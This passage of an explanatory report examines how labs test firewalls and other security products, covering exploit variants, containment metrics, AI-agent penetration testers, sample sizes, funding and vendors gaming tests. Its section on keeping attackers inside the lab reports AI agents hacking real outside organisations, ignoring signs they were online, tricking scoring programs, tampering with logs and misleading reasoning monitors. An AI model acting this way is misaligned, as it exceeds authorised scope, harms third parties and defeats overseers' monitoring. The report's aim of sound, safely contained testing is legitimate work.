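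The lab has to test the exploit on the unfixed version first. If the exploit fails there, its failure on the fixed version doesn't show that the fix works, because the lab may have got the exploit wrong or missed a condition like the recent restart.

It then runs the original exploit against the fixed version, followed by variants. An exploit usually has one part that triggers the flaw and many parts that the attacker can change freely, such as file names or the commands to run afterwards. A signature that looks for the changeable parts will block the published exploit but miss the next one. CyberRatings.org found several signatures for a single CVE in its 2024 round, and some protected better than others. It thought vendors might write signatures for individual exploits to cover a well-known flaw quickly, and that this leaves gaps if they never add a more general rule. *Enterprise Firewall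 Comparative Test Results Show That Encryption and Evasions Matter*, which reports an earlier round, adds that hurried signatures can also block harmless traffic, and that a single badly written one can noticeably slow a firewall.

Three made-up signatures for the invented login flaw illustrate the difference:

| What the signature blocks | Original exploit | Variants blocked | Ordinary logins blocked |
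|---|---|---|---|
| Requests containing a phrase from the published exploit | Blocked | 4 of 20 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Every login request above a certain length | Blocked | 20 of 20 | 60 of 1,000 |
| Requests with the malformed field that triggers the flaw | Blocked | 19 of 20 | 1 of 1,000 |

A lab that tried only the original exploit would give all three full marks. The phrase-matching signature stops hardly anyone who edits the exploit. The length limit stops every attack but locks out 6 percent of legitimate logins. The signature that checks the malformed field is clearly the best, and the vendor needs to see the one variant it missed.

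When the lab tests a patch, the useful variants are those that reach the faulty code by another route, as in the timeline above. The lab should also check that the patch has not broken anything, because a customer who has to remove it is vulnerable again.

### How quickly do defences respond?

The third aim is response and containment. Its most obvious measure, average detection time, can improve when a product misses attacks.

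Suppose a lab runs ten attacks against a product. The product detects eight after five minutes each and misses the other two. Its average detection time is five minutes, because the missed attacks have no detection time to include. A rival product detects the same eight after five minutes each and the other two after an hour each. Its average is 16 minutes, so it looks three times slower, even though it was just as fast on the first eight and caught two more attacks. The median doesn't distinguish the products, because it is five minutes for both.

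The lab can avoid this by counting all the attacks it launched:

share contained by time *t* = attacks contained within *t* / all attacks launched

If each product cuts the intruder off at the moment of detection, the results are:

| | First product | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, detected attacks only | 5 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Contained within 5 minutes | 80% | 80% |
| Contained within 1 hour | 80% | 100% |
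| Contained within 24 hours | 80% | 100% |

Many products only raise an alert, though, so the time to containment includes the wait for somebody to act. If a person needs 40 minutes to read each alert and disconnect the machine, neither product has contained anything after five minutes, and both have contained 80 percent after an hour. The lab therefore has to publish who responded, and how, along with the times. It could sensibly measure the product's automatic response alone, then again with a fixed delay to represent the staff's response time.

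The lab also needs firm rules for when to start and stop the clock. Starting it is easier than in a real break-in, where investigators have to work out afterwards when the intruder arrived, because the lab launched the attack and knows to the second when it gained a foothold. To decide when to stop the clock, the testers should try to take the next step in the attack instead of relying on the product's dashboard. If the product has cut off an infected laptop but the testers already have an administrator's password and can log in from another machine, the attack has not been contained.

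The choice of times also matters, and the lab should fix them before the test. In Poireault's report, SE Labs' chief executive, Simon Edwards, gives "machine-speed threats" as one reason for PIVOT. The share contained after 24 hours would be almost irrelevant against an AI agent that moves from machine to machine within minutes, but it might be the most useful figure in the table against a spy who stays for months.

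### What customers can test themselves

Companies can already run attacks on their own systems continuously. Breach and attack simulation products automatically imitate an attacker's steps, such as downloading a harmless file that resembles malware, and record which defences react. Securosis described manual versions of this in 2013, such as sending traffic to servers known to control infected computers. Cisco Talos advised companies in a June 2026 newsletter to check their defences with penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, and "purple team" exercises, in which attackers and defenders work together, so that staff know what to do in a real incident.

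Simulations on a company's own network can find problems that an outside lab cannot. In 2025 CISA described how intruders had broken into a US federal agency through a known flaw in GeoServer, a program for publishing maps. NSS Labs observes that each such report leaves security chiefs asking "Would this have worked against us?" A lab can test whether a firewall blocks the GeoServer exploit on the lab's network, but not whether someone at the company has exempted the map server from inspection or whether the alerts go to a mailbox nobody reads.

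But simulation has limits that an outside lab does not share. A company can't release real ransomware on the systems that run its payroll, so its simulated attacks stop short of doing harm. A product may then ignore an imitation of an attack it would have stopped, or recognise and block the simulator itself. A lab can let an attack run to the end on machines it will wipe afterwards. The company also tests only the products it owns, so it can't learn whether a rival's would do better. Companies may also leave out the harder attacks. Most large companies did not test for evasions at all, according to CyberRatings.org's earlier round, although evasions decided the rankings in 2025.

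### What vendors can find in their own code

Vendors have access to their products' source code, which customers and labs usually lack. In *How AI can transform cybersecurity research*, Grieco (2026), Cisco's chief security and trust officer, describes how Cisco used AI models to scan 1.8 billion lines of its code, in more than 25 programming languages, in eight weeks. Grieco estimates that an excellent human team would have needed eight years. Previously, Cisco had to choose which parts of a product to examine. The system works with different AI models, and Cisco tried it with six. Human experts and AI both check each finding before it goes to the engineers.

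Grieco says that fewer than 3 percent of the results were false positives, whereas older tools often produced one useful finding in 10,000 warnings. If that is right, it's a large improvement, because engineers can look at every report. But like a firewall's false-positive rate, the figure doesn't measure what the system missed. Cisco could estimate the misses by planting known flaws in a copy of the code and counting how many the models found. In the article, Grieco doesn't give such an estimate or say how many flaws the scan found, only that the findings were "extensive".

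A vendor's code scan can reach code that an outside tester might never trigger, even before the product goes on sale. A lab testing from the outside could easily miss a flaw like Cisco's login bypass, which someone reading the code at least has a chance of noticing. Vendors' scans are probably better at finding flaws in the security product itself, which the public tests mostly ignore.

However, they are a poor substitute for attacking the finished product. Cisco cannot learn from a firewall's code what share of this month's malware the firewall blocks, or how many customers have left decryption off. Grieco himself advises companies to confirm findings in environments that resemble real use. Outsiders also have to take the vendor's word for the results, whereas a lab can attack the product without asking the vendor for anything.

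The outside lab could use the results of both kinds of testing. If customers agreed to share their simulations, these could help the lab learn which settings and exceptions are common. When a vendor fixes a flaw it found in its own code, the lab can check the fix with variants, as it would any other fix. At the pace of the first scan, Cisco could scan its whole code base about six times a year, and each scan could lead to a new batch of tests.

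## Can a test that adapts still give comparable results?

In the invented firewall example, the lab's retest used the 20 old attacks and ten new ones. The old attacks show whether the product has improved, and the new ones show whether the improvement extends to attacks the vendor had not seen. Liles wants tests to be both adaptive and repeatable, but each quality tends to undermine the other. Vendors can learn the attacks if every product faces the same ones, but no two products take the same test if the tester adapts to each.

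### Learning the exam

Suppose a firewall stops 90 percent of attacks, both in general and in a lab's fixed set of 300. The lab sends the vendor the 30 attacks that got through. The vendor writes a narrow signature for each, and the firewall scores 100 percent in the next round, although it still misses 10 percent of other attacks. The vendor may not have intended this, since engineers naturally start with the failures they know about.

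Vendors have more trouble preparing for an adaptive tester, but its results are harder to interpret. Suppose an AI agent gets past firewall A on its third attempt and firewall B on its sixtieth, after discovering that B mishandles compressed files. A is probably weaker, but if the agent had happened to try compressed files first, B would have failed at once. The result therefore depends on the agent's skill and luck as well as on the firewall. If the lab switches to a better AI model in June, every product will seem to get worse that month. Once the model's developer withdraws the old version, nobody can repeat the May test.

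Parts of an adaptive test can still be repeatable. When an agent gets in, another lab can replay the steps in its log against the same version and settings. But if an agent fails to get in after ten hours, replaying its steps shows only that those steps fail, and a second agent might try others. An adaptive test can therefore provide repeatable proof that a product has a weakness, but only statistical evidence that it is strong.

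### AI agents and human professionals

Good human penetration testers have always adapted to their targets, but few buyers could afford to employ them continuously. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do the same work by having ten professionals and several agents look for flaws in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The team also built its own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate module checks their findings.

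| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The score combines the difficulty and severity of the flaws. ARTEMIS with a mix of models ranked second overall and would have ranked second or third on difficulty, severity or the number of valid findings alone, so its high rank doesn't depend much on the formula.

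The agents' main weakness was false findings. Eight of the ten professionals submitted none. ARTEMIS once saw a server's success code and reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. A lab that accepted such a report in a product test would count a blocked attack as successful. Labs therefore need proof independent of the agent's report, such as a secret file that the agent can retrieve only by breaking in.

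The agents also missed different flaws than people did. Eight in ten professionals found a serious flaw that required using a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS missed it. ARTEMIS did break into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page. If a lab used only AI testers, a product with a weak graphical console might look better than it should.

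A 16-hour ARTEMIS run cost $291 with GPT-5 and $944 with the mix of models, or about $18 and $59 an hour. Lin and colleagues put a professional's cost at about $60 an hour. The agents' figures exclude the cost of the researcher who watched them the whole time, ready to stop them. But these were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably find more.

The study has a more serious limitation for Talos's purposes: the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues therefore measured how well agents find flaws, but not how well they get past working defences, which a test of security products has to measure.

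### The same test twice

To compare two products, a lab needs a tester that performs about equally well each time. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four older models 100 times each against a machine with three deliberately weak services. The models broke into all three services in 85, 61, 56 and 25 runs. GPT-4o-mini, which succeeded 56 times, took 98 different routes. If a lab ran that model once against each of two identical products, it would get different results about half the time.

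Agents that look for bugs in code also give different results from run to run. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes running an AI bug-finder ten times on the same version of Pillow, an image-handling library. The runs produced 243 distinct findings, of which only 56 appeared in every run and 55 appeared in just one. An average run reported about 134. Almost all the variation arose because the model labeled a piece of code faulty in one run and harmless in another.

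*Agentic Security* (2026) describes two customers of an AI scanning service who got different numbers of findings from code that had not changed. The paper explains why this is hard to prevent:

chance that two runs make all the same decisions ≤ *κ*^*L*

Here *L* is the number of decisions in which the model's choice is partly random, and *κ* is the highest chance that any one of them comes out the same way in two runs. If *κ* is 0.99 and *L* is 200, two runs match at most 13 percent of the time. Developers can lower the model's "temperature", which controls how random its choices are. If that raises *κ* to 0.995, the limit rises to 37 percent. If they instead keep *κ* at 0.99 and have ordinary software make all but 50 of the decisions, the limit rises to 61 percent.

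A system called CHECKMATE takes the second approach by leaving much of the planning to a conventional program. According to *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025), it solved every task in all three attempts, whereas Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, did so for about 75 percent of the tasks. But vendors may find a more predictable tester easier to anticipate.

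A lab also doesn't need its test runs to match exactly. Two runs can follow different steps and still produce the same verdict on a product, which is what buyers mainly care about.

The product's response to the same attack may vary too, since many security products now use AI to judge files, messages or behaviour. Suppose such a product blocks an attack 90 percent of the time. A lab that tries the attack once will usually record it as blocked, but an attacker who can try ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting through at least once. Labs should repeat each attack on these products and report how often it succeeded. NSS Labs already repeats its harmless samples.

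### Cisco's red teaming with Claude Mythos

Cisco offers both fixed and adaptive tests, though not of firewalls. *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 9 November 2026) announced that Cisco would use Claude Mythos for red teaming (authorised attack exercises) against customers' own AI applications and agents.

Cisco's standard test runs through thousands of known types of attack in minutes. For an adaptive test, the customer describes its concerns in plain language. The system then studies the target, writes attacks for it, and changes tactics based on the target's responses. Mythos will help plan and write the attacks. Since each customer chooses its own criteria, nobody could use the adaptive results to rank one company's system against another's.

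Cisco says the service attacks only targets that the customer has permission to test, ties each exercise to a named operator, and keeps records for a full audit. Customers choose the target and the objective but cannot use Mythos directly. *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* (Narcisi, 2026) reports that Cisco also runs the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and controls what it can reach. These are sensible limits on who attacks what, and they provide a record of each exercise, but they don't establish that a second exercise would find the same weaknesses. When Cisco announced the service, it was still "coming soon" for selected companies, so there were no results to check.

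Cisco also stress-tests its own defences this way. Its *AI-Powered Cyberattack Defense* (2026) describes work with an earlier version of Mythos and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as part of that effort.

### How many attacks does a lab need?

A product that stops all 300 attacks in a test may still miss about 1 percent of attacks in the long run. If the attacks are independent and the product's true miss rate is *p*, its chance of stopping all 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is just under 1 percent, so the lab can rule out only higher miss rates with 95 percent confidence.

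| Attacks, all of them stopped | Miss rate the product could still have |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 55 | 5.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row is the size of AV-Comparatives' hand-run test.

Telling two good products apart takes far more attacks. The usual formula for the number per product is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of attacks that the two products stop. The number 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference between equal products to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For products that stop 98 and 99 percent of attacks, *n* is about 2,300. The 3,326 exploits in the 2025 firewall comparison would be enough if they were independent, but the 317 in the Zscaler test would not.

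Comparing two products takes fewer attacks if both face the same fixed set, because the lab only has to look at the attacks on which they differ. In the best case, when the better product stops everything the other one stops, about 800 attacks are enough. A tester who invents new attacks for each product doesn't get this reduction.

Attacks are rarely independent, though. An AI agent can easily turn one exploit into ten variants, and a product that stops one will probably stop most of the others. Suppose the 300 attacks consist of 30 families with ten variants each, and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. (At 0, one variant's result would reveal nothing about the others, and at 1, the product would stop either the whole family or none of it.) The attacks then carry as much information as

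300 / [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5] ≈ 55

independent ones. A perfect score now leaves room for a miss rate of 5.3 percent instead of 1 percent.

The lab needs more families, because more variants would hardly help. With 1,000 variants in each family, it would run 30,000 attacks that count as only 60 independent ones. At the same correlation, the 5,752 disguised attacks in NSS Labs' firewall test, which fall into 53 categories, would count as about 105. The true correlation may be quite different, but a large attack count is hard to interpret without the number of distinct types.

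In an adaptive test, the attempts depend on one another by design, so the lab should count complete campaigns, each against a fresh copy of the product, instead of single attempts. Distinguishing a product that contains 80 percent of campaigns from one that contains 90 percent takes about 200 campaigns per product. At the prices of the two ARTEMIS versions, that would cost $58,000 to $189,000 per product.

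Simpler attacks are much cheaper. *PentestChain* (2026) cites an average of $3.52 per run for an older agent that exploits publicly known flaws, and notes that these costs add up under continuous testing. At that price, 2,300 runs cost about $8,100. Repeating them daily would cost a lab nearly $3 million a year for one product.

Frequent comparisons also produce false alarms. If a lab compares two equally good products every week and accepts a 5 percent risk of error each time, it has a 93 percent chance of reporting at least one false difference during the year. It could reduce the weekly risk to 0.1 percent, but it would then need about 5,000 attacks per product each week.

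### Combining fixed and adaptive tests

A reasonable compromise is to run a fixed core of attacks against every product, add a session with an adaptive attacker, and publish the two results separately. Buyers can use the core results to compare products. The adaptive session shows weaknesses the core missed, and a product that does well on the core but badly against the adaptive attacker may have been tuned to the core attacks.

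The core would go out of date, so the lab might replace a tenth of it each month. Consecutive rounds would then share most of their attacks, and the lab could measure how much of a change in the score came from the new ones. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to keep such a set affordable. They use past results to find a smaller group of targets that best predicts the full results within a budget, such as 40 percent of the usual cost. Most of them work for Ethiack, which sells penetration testing, and their method evaluates AI testers instead of security products, but the idea should carry over. They also recommend running the full set periodically, because the smaller group may stop being a good predictor. A smaller core is also easier for vendors to learn.

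The lab could also replay every successful adaptive attack against the other products to find, with little extra work, weaknesses that several products share. But using the replays in a ranking would be unfair, because an agent that develops an attack against firewall A tailors it to A.

Each adaptive session should have the same budget, or the lab could try harder against one vendor's product. It is less clear what the budget should measure. If every session lasts ten hours, a firewall that delays each connection by a few seconds uses up some of the attacker's time without blocking anything. Such delays could matter a lot, because Erdem found that the attacking tools, not the models' computation, took most of the time in a typical run. A limit on money or on the number of attempts avoids this problem but gives less information about how long a product would resist attack.

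Agents may not use the whole budget either. In the university study, Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes. The lab could report the success rate of campaigns at several spending levels and how many agents stopped early.

The lab has to repeat each session and decide how to combine the runs. Conde and colleagues recommend reporting both the average run and the pooled findings of all runs. For one agent, pooling three runs nearly doubled the share of known flaws it found. For another, false findings accumulated so quickly that its pooled score was lower than its average score. In a product test, reporting both would cover an attacker who tries once (the average) and one who keeps trying (the pooled result).

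However, repeating a test can change the product's behaviour. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) warns that repeated runs cost more and may trigger detection. A security product that detects the first run may block the tester's address before the second, or send the attack file to its vendor. The lab can restore its own copy of the product between runs, but it can't erase the file from the vendor's cloud service.

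Full logs help to explain test results. Claude succeeded in 61 of Erdem's 100 runs because an outage at Anthropic cut the other 39 short. An early draft of the paper treated the outage's error messages as safety refusals, which Erdem corrected after checking the complete logs. A lab that recorded only successes and failures could likewise mistake an outage for a strong defence. A separate audit of the program that ran the tests showed that Claude had accidentally been run at a higher temperature than the other models.

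A useful log would include the versions and settings of the model and the product, every command, and every response. The lab would have to withhold the logs of successful attacks until customers had installed a fix, but other labs could check them in confidence.

Hidden tests make it harder for vendors to learn the attacks in advance. The lab could write the attacks, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file containing them before testing, and release the attacks some months later. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, so outsiders could check that the lab hadn't swapped the attacks after seeing the results. But many products send suspicious files to their vendors for analysis, so a vendor could see much of the hidden set during the first round. A continuous programme would use up hidden attacks much faster than an annual test does.

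### Keeping the attacker inside the lab

In 2026, AI agents from several companies reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic analysed four such incidents involving its Claude models. The same outside partner had built all the test environments. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Its instructions also didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it broke into the systems of real organisations.

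In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved. They worked for days to trick the program that scored them and tried to tamper with logs.

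This can also happen without a mistake in the setup. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took actions they had not authorised.

Most importantly, a testing lab's network has to block outside traffic, whatever the agent believes or has been told. Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The instructions should still name the permitted targets, because at least one of the models became much less likely to attack when it saw clues that it was not authorised to. The scoring program and the logs should be on machines the agents cannot reach, since otherwise an agent that broke in could rewrite the evidence.

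The lab should also judge agents by their actions rather than their explanations. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, those that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the most serious case because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour. Cisco plans to use Mythos 5 in its red teaming with safeguards for authorised testing, whereas the models in Anthropic's incidents ran without their usual safeguards.

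Continuous testing increases the risk because the lab rebuilds its environments often. If one rebuild in 1,000 left an internet connection open by mistake, a lab that rebuilt seven environments every day would have a 92 percent chance of at least one mistake in a year. Lin and colleagues had somebody watch their agents at all times, but doing this all year would be expensive. The lab could instead have a simple program try to reach the internet before each test, and cancel the test if the program connects.

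Security products make isolation harder because many rely on the vendor's cloud to check files and web addresses. Without that connection, the lab would be testing a weaker product than customers use. The lab could allow traffic only between the product and its vendor, but an agent that took over the product could use the same connection. The lab would probably do better to test features that need the cloud with fixed attacks it has already checked, and to run adaptive agents only on a closed network.

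## Who would pay, and could the tester stay independent?

Buyers would gain the most from continuous testing, but vendors fund much of today's testing. A vendor that pays a lab, or can refuse to take part, has some influence over how hard the test is and what the lab publishes.

### Why buyers struggle to judge products

In 2020 a group called Debate Security published a study of whether security products work, based on more than 100 interviews with security chiefs, vendors, testers and others. It compared the market to the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970, where sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't.

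Suppose a strong firewall is worth $100,000 a year to a company, a weak one is worth $40,000, and half the firewalls on sale are weak. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $70,000, the average of the two. If the strong firewall costs its vendor $80,000 a year to provide, the vendor has to cut quality or leave the market. With a test that buyers trusted, the vendor could charge up to $100,000.

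Interviews are good evidence that people in the industry see this problem, but weak evidence of how much worse it makes the products. SE Labs' *How they sell security and we buy it* also describes security marketing as full of misleading claims, though SE Labs sells product testing and so has a commercial interest in saying this.

Even if test results are valuable to buyers, each buyer does better if others pay for them. The results tend to become public anyway, because the winning vendors advertise them.

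Buyers can also press vendors for evidence at almost no cost. In August 2026 technology companies published a letter on cyber defence in the age of AI, which more than 200 companies had signed by 1 September. The signatories endorsed three measures: coverage, speed of containment and whether fixes work. The last two are also on Liles's list. The letter set no binding targets, so a CyberScoop commentary, *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), urged buyers to add the measures to the questionnaires that vendors fill in before a sale. But vendors write the answers, and most buyers would need an outside test to check them.

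### How labs earn their money

Most of SE Labs' testing is private. According to its *Public and private testing*, the lab pays for public comparisons by selling consultancy to security vendors. It does not let one vendor sponsor a comparison with its rivals, and vendors in a comparison must agree to publication before the test starts. But a vendor that pays for a report on its product alone can see the results before deciding whether to publish.

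A vendor that could choose which results to publish would benefit much more under continuous testing. Suppose a product stops 80 percent of attacks in the long run, and each test consists of 20 independent attacks. The product has a 7 percent chance of stopping at least 19 of them in each test. With four tests a year, the vendor has a 25 percent chance of at least one such result. With weekly tests, the chance is 98 percent. The vendor could therefore advertise a score of 95 percent or better almost every year, without anyone falsifying a number. To prevent this, a continuous programme would have to publish every result.

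Vendors can enter AV-Comparatives' public tests for free. AV-Comparatives says its income comes from the European Union, the regional government of Tyrol, the University of Innsbruck, and fees for commissioned tests, consultancy and use of its logos. It doesn't give amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on vendors.

The original NSS Labs also sold vendors the right to advertise their results. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* argued that the lab stayed objective because it didn't know in advance which vendors would do well. That removes one reason to favour a particular vendor. But if only winners buy licences, the lab earns four times as much from a test with eight winners as from a test with two, so it has a reason to make the test easy for everyone. The same FAQ told readers to assume that a vendor paid for any test that nobody failed.

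NSS Labs' other income came from subscriptions, which it sold to companies that buy security products. Subscribers want hard tests, so this income gives a lab the opposite incentive, to make its tests harder. That incentive may be too strong, because a few dramatic failures make a subscription look necessary. A lab that sells subscriptions also has to keep something back from the public, or nobody would subscribe.

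SE Labs also compares products for companies that are about to buy one, and tests start-ups' technology for investors. These customers want accurate results before they spend money, but have little reason to share them afterwards.

Public funding doesn't depend on which product scores best, but it can be cut for reasons unrelated to the test. A programme that has to run every day is more exposed to such cuts than one that runs once a year.

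Nonprofit status doesn't guarantee much distance from vendors either. CyberRatings.org, which published the 2025 firewall comparison, is a nonprofit, but NSS Labs, which ran the tests, is a company that also sells confidential testing to vendors. Vikram Phatak was chief executive of both at the time. Cathy Main was president of the nonprofit and ran marketing at the company, according to news coverage collected by NSS Labs. The harsh ratings suggest that vendors' payments did little to improve their results, but buyers have to take the separation between the two businesses largely on trust.

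### What continuous testing would cost

AV-Comparatives and SE Labs describe their services without giving prices. MITRE Engenuity's page for vendors who might take part in MITRE's test, *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, also gives no prices. Liles leaves the cost of sustaining his model to further research.

A rough cost estimate for a programme covering ten products can combine the AI costs from earlier studies with the size of MITRE's team, assuming that an employee costs $150,000 a year.

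| Expense | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Building environments, writing exploits, handling disputes | 12 to 15 people, the size of MITRE's evaluation team in 2025 | $1.8–2.3 million |
| Watching the AI agents day and night | Five people in shifts | $0.75 million |
| Fixed attacks | 2,300 per product each month, at $3.52 each | $1.0 million |
| Adaptive attacks | 200 campaigns per product each quarter, at $291 to $944 each | $2.3–7.6 million |

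The total cost is about $6 million to $12 million a year, or $600,000 to $1.2 million per product. If each campaign takes 16 hours, about 15 agents would be running at any moment, which is a lot for one person to watch.

Testing frequency affects the cost of adaptive attacks more than any other expense. If the lab ran its 200 campaigns every week instead of every quarter, the adaptive attacks alone would cost $30 million to $98 million. The lab could afford to rerun fixed attacks often but would have to ration adaptive ones. These figures use 2025 prices for AI agents, which may be badly out of date.

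The estimate leaves out hardware, product licences and lawyers. Licences could be a large expense, because a lab that keeps five configurations of each of ten products running needs 50 working copies all year, rather than for the few weeks an annual test takes.

Labs that already test often would have less to add to test continuously. SE Labs' *Our services* lists a minimum of eight weeks for each quarterly evaluation, so some of the lab's equipment is presumably in use for more than half the year.

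A large vendor could pay $1 million a year without much difficulty, but a start-up probably couldn't. A flat fee would therefore leave buyers with the least information about small vendors, whose products they already know least about. If 200 companies that buy security products shared the bill instead, each would pay $30,000 to $60,000.

### NSS Labs and the vendors

In February 2017 the security company CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs and asked a federal court to stop the lab from publishing a report that rated CrowdStrike's endpoint product, Falcon, "Caution." CrowdStrike called the testing faulty and incomplete. The judge refused, and the lab released the report at that year's RSA Conference, according to TechTarget.

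NSS Labs and CrowdStrike settled in 2019, and NSS Labs retracted its test results for CrowdStrike's Falcon and apologised. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* adds that the lab had continued its public tests of Falcon with software it got through a reseller.

Both sides of the argument about independence can use this case. The lab obtained a product without the vendor's help and published a bad result over the vendor's objections, as an independent tester should be able to. But the objections seem to have been at least partly right, and the result stood for two years. The admission was part of a negotiated settlement, so it is weaker evidence than a proper retest would have been.

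On 18 September 2018, before that case ended, NSS Labs filed an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the standards body AMTSO, which had adopted a testing standard that NSS Labs opposed. According to Competition Policy International's *NSS Labs Files Antitrust Suit Against Multiple Cybersecurity Vendors*, the complaint alleged that the defendants had threatened not to do business with testers who voted against the standard. Vendors outnumber testers in AMTSO, as Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* notes, so such a boycott could ruin a lab even if its tests were good.

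The US government gave the court its views without joining either side. The US Department of Justice's *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc., et al* (2019) records this statement of interest, dated 26 June 2019.

On 13 August 2019 the judge dismissed the claims but let NSS Labs amend its complaint. According to TechTarget, the lab had not shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market, or that ESET and AMTSO had taken part in it. TechTarget reports that NSS Labs then dropped the case, but Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that represented Symantec, says the lab filed an amended complaint in October. The defendants moved to dismiss that one too. NSS Labs (2019) withdrew the suit on 3 December "without prejudice", which means it could have sued again, and no court decided whether vendors had threatened the labs.

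AMTSO then asked the court to make NSS Labs pay its legal fees. A judge was still considering the request in April 2020, according to Law360.

A private equity company took over NSS Labs in 2019, and the lab closed in 2020, blaming the pandemic. Its fights with vendors can't have helped, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the closure. Phatak, who founded the original lab, relaunched it in 2025 with its partners and executives as owners.

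Buyers could easily have lost 13 years of test records when the lab closed, but CyberRatings.org has offered the lab's archive since 2022. A continuous programme would need somebody else to hold copies of its evidence from the start, so that buyers could still use it if the programme's lab closed.

### Products tuned for the test

Some vendors have cheated. In 2015 AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had sent them antivirus products that used a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender. The versions for users in Qihoo's main markets had that engine turned off and used a weaker one of Qihoo's own. The three labs withdrew the company's certificates for the year. They soon did the same to Tencent, another Chinese company, after finding that it had optimised its products in ways that improved test scores but did little for users.

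Vendors can also get a flattering result without sending a special version of their product. Forrester analyst Allie Mellen warned that vendors who advertise 100 percent in MITRE's test are probably showing only part of their results, using settings unrealistic for a customer, or treating the exercise as a competition, according to SecurityWeek. Elastic, which also sells security software, says the financial incentive to advertise high scores leads directly to such massaging of test methods.

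Continuous testing would make one kind of cheating harder and another easier. A vendor can prepare a special version for a two-week test, but keeping it up all year takes more work and requires more people to stay quiet. But many products download new rules every day, and the vendor may be able to identify the lab by its licence number or internet address and send it better rules than customers get. The lab could buy its copies under another name and compare their files with those on volunteers' machines. It would also have to check the vendor's cloud service, which might give the lab and customers different results without any visible change in the files.

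### Why vendors left the MITRE test

Vendors who dislike a voluntary test can stop taking part. MITRE's test of enterprise products, which replays attacks by real groups, had 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Poireault.

Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would skip that year's MITRE test. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September. All three said they wanted to concentrate on developing their products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* largely accepts this explanation, but adds that economic conditions and changes in the market probably played a part.

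Charles Clancy of MITRE agreed that the test takes a lot of vendors' time. He also conceded that his team may have made the 2025 round too hard, and that an annual forum where vendors helped set the test's aims had lapsed. A product manager at another vendor, ManageEngine, said two changes had made a good score harder to get. In 2024 MITRE started recording how many alerts each product raised, and in 2025 it added cloud systems.

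Some critics thought the test had stopped being useful. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike called it "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily to win publicity. He suspected that budget pressure on MITRE had given some vendors a chance to step back. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck thought the test had become a distraction from building better products.

The vendors' explanation is probably true but incomplete. Palo Alto Networks (2025) said it had detected 100 percent of the techniques in the two previous rounds. It couldn't improve on that result, and a harder test gave it a good chance of doing worse. It also found the resources to join PIVOT, SE Labs' test of complete attacks, less than a year later.

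In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE's own account from autumn 2025, Trifiletti attributed the changes in participation to the "natural tempo" of the programme and vendors' priorities. This explanation is hard to accept after two large falls in a row.

MITRE has nonetheless made changes that address the complaints. Clancy promised to bring back the vendor forum for 2026, and in February 2026 MITRE set up an advisory council for the wider ATT&CK programme. *RSAC Conference 2026* (MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2026) advertised a unified scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results" for the 2026 test.

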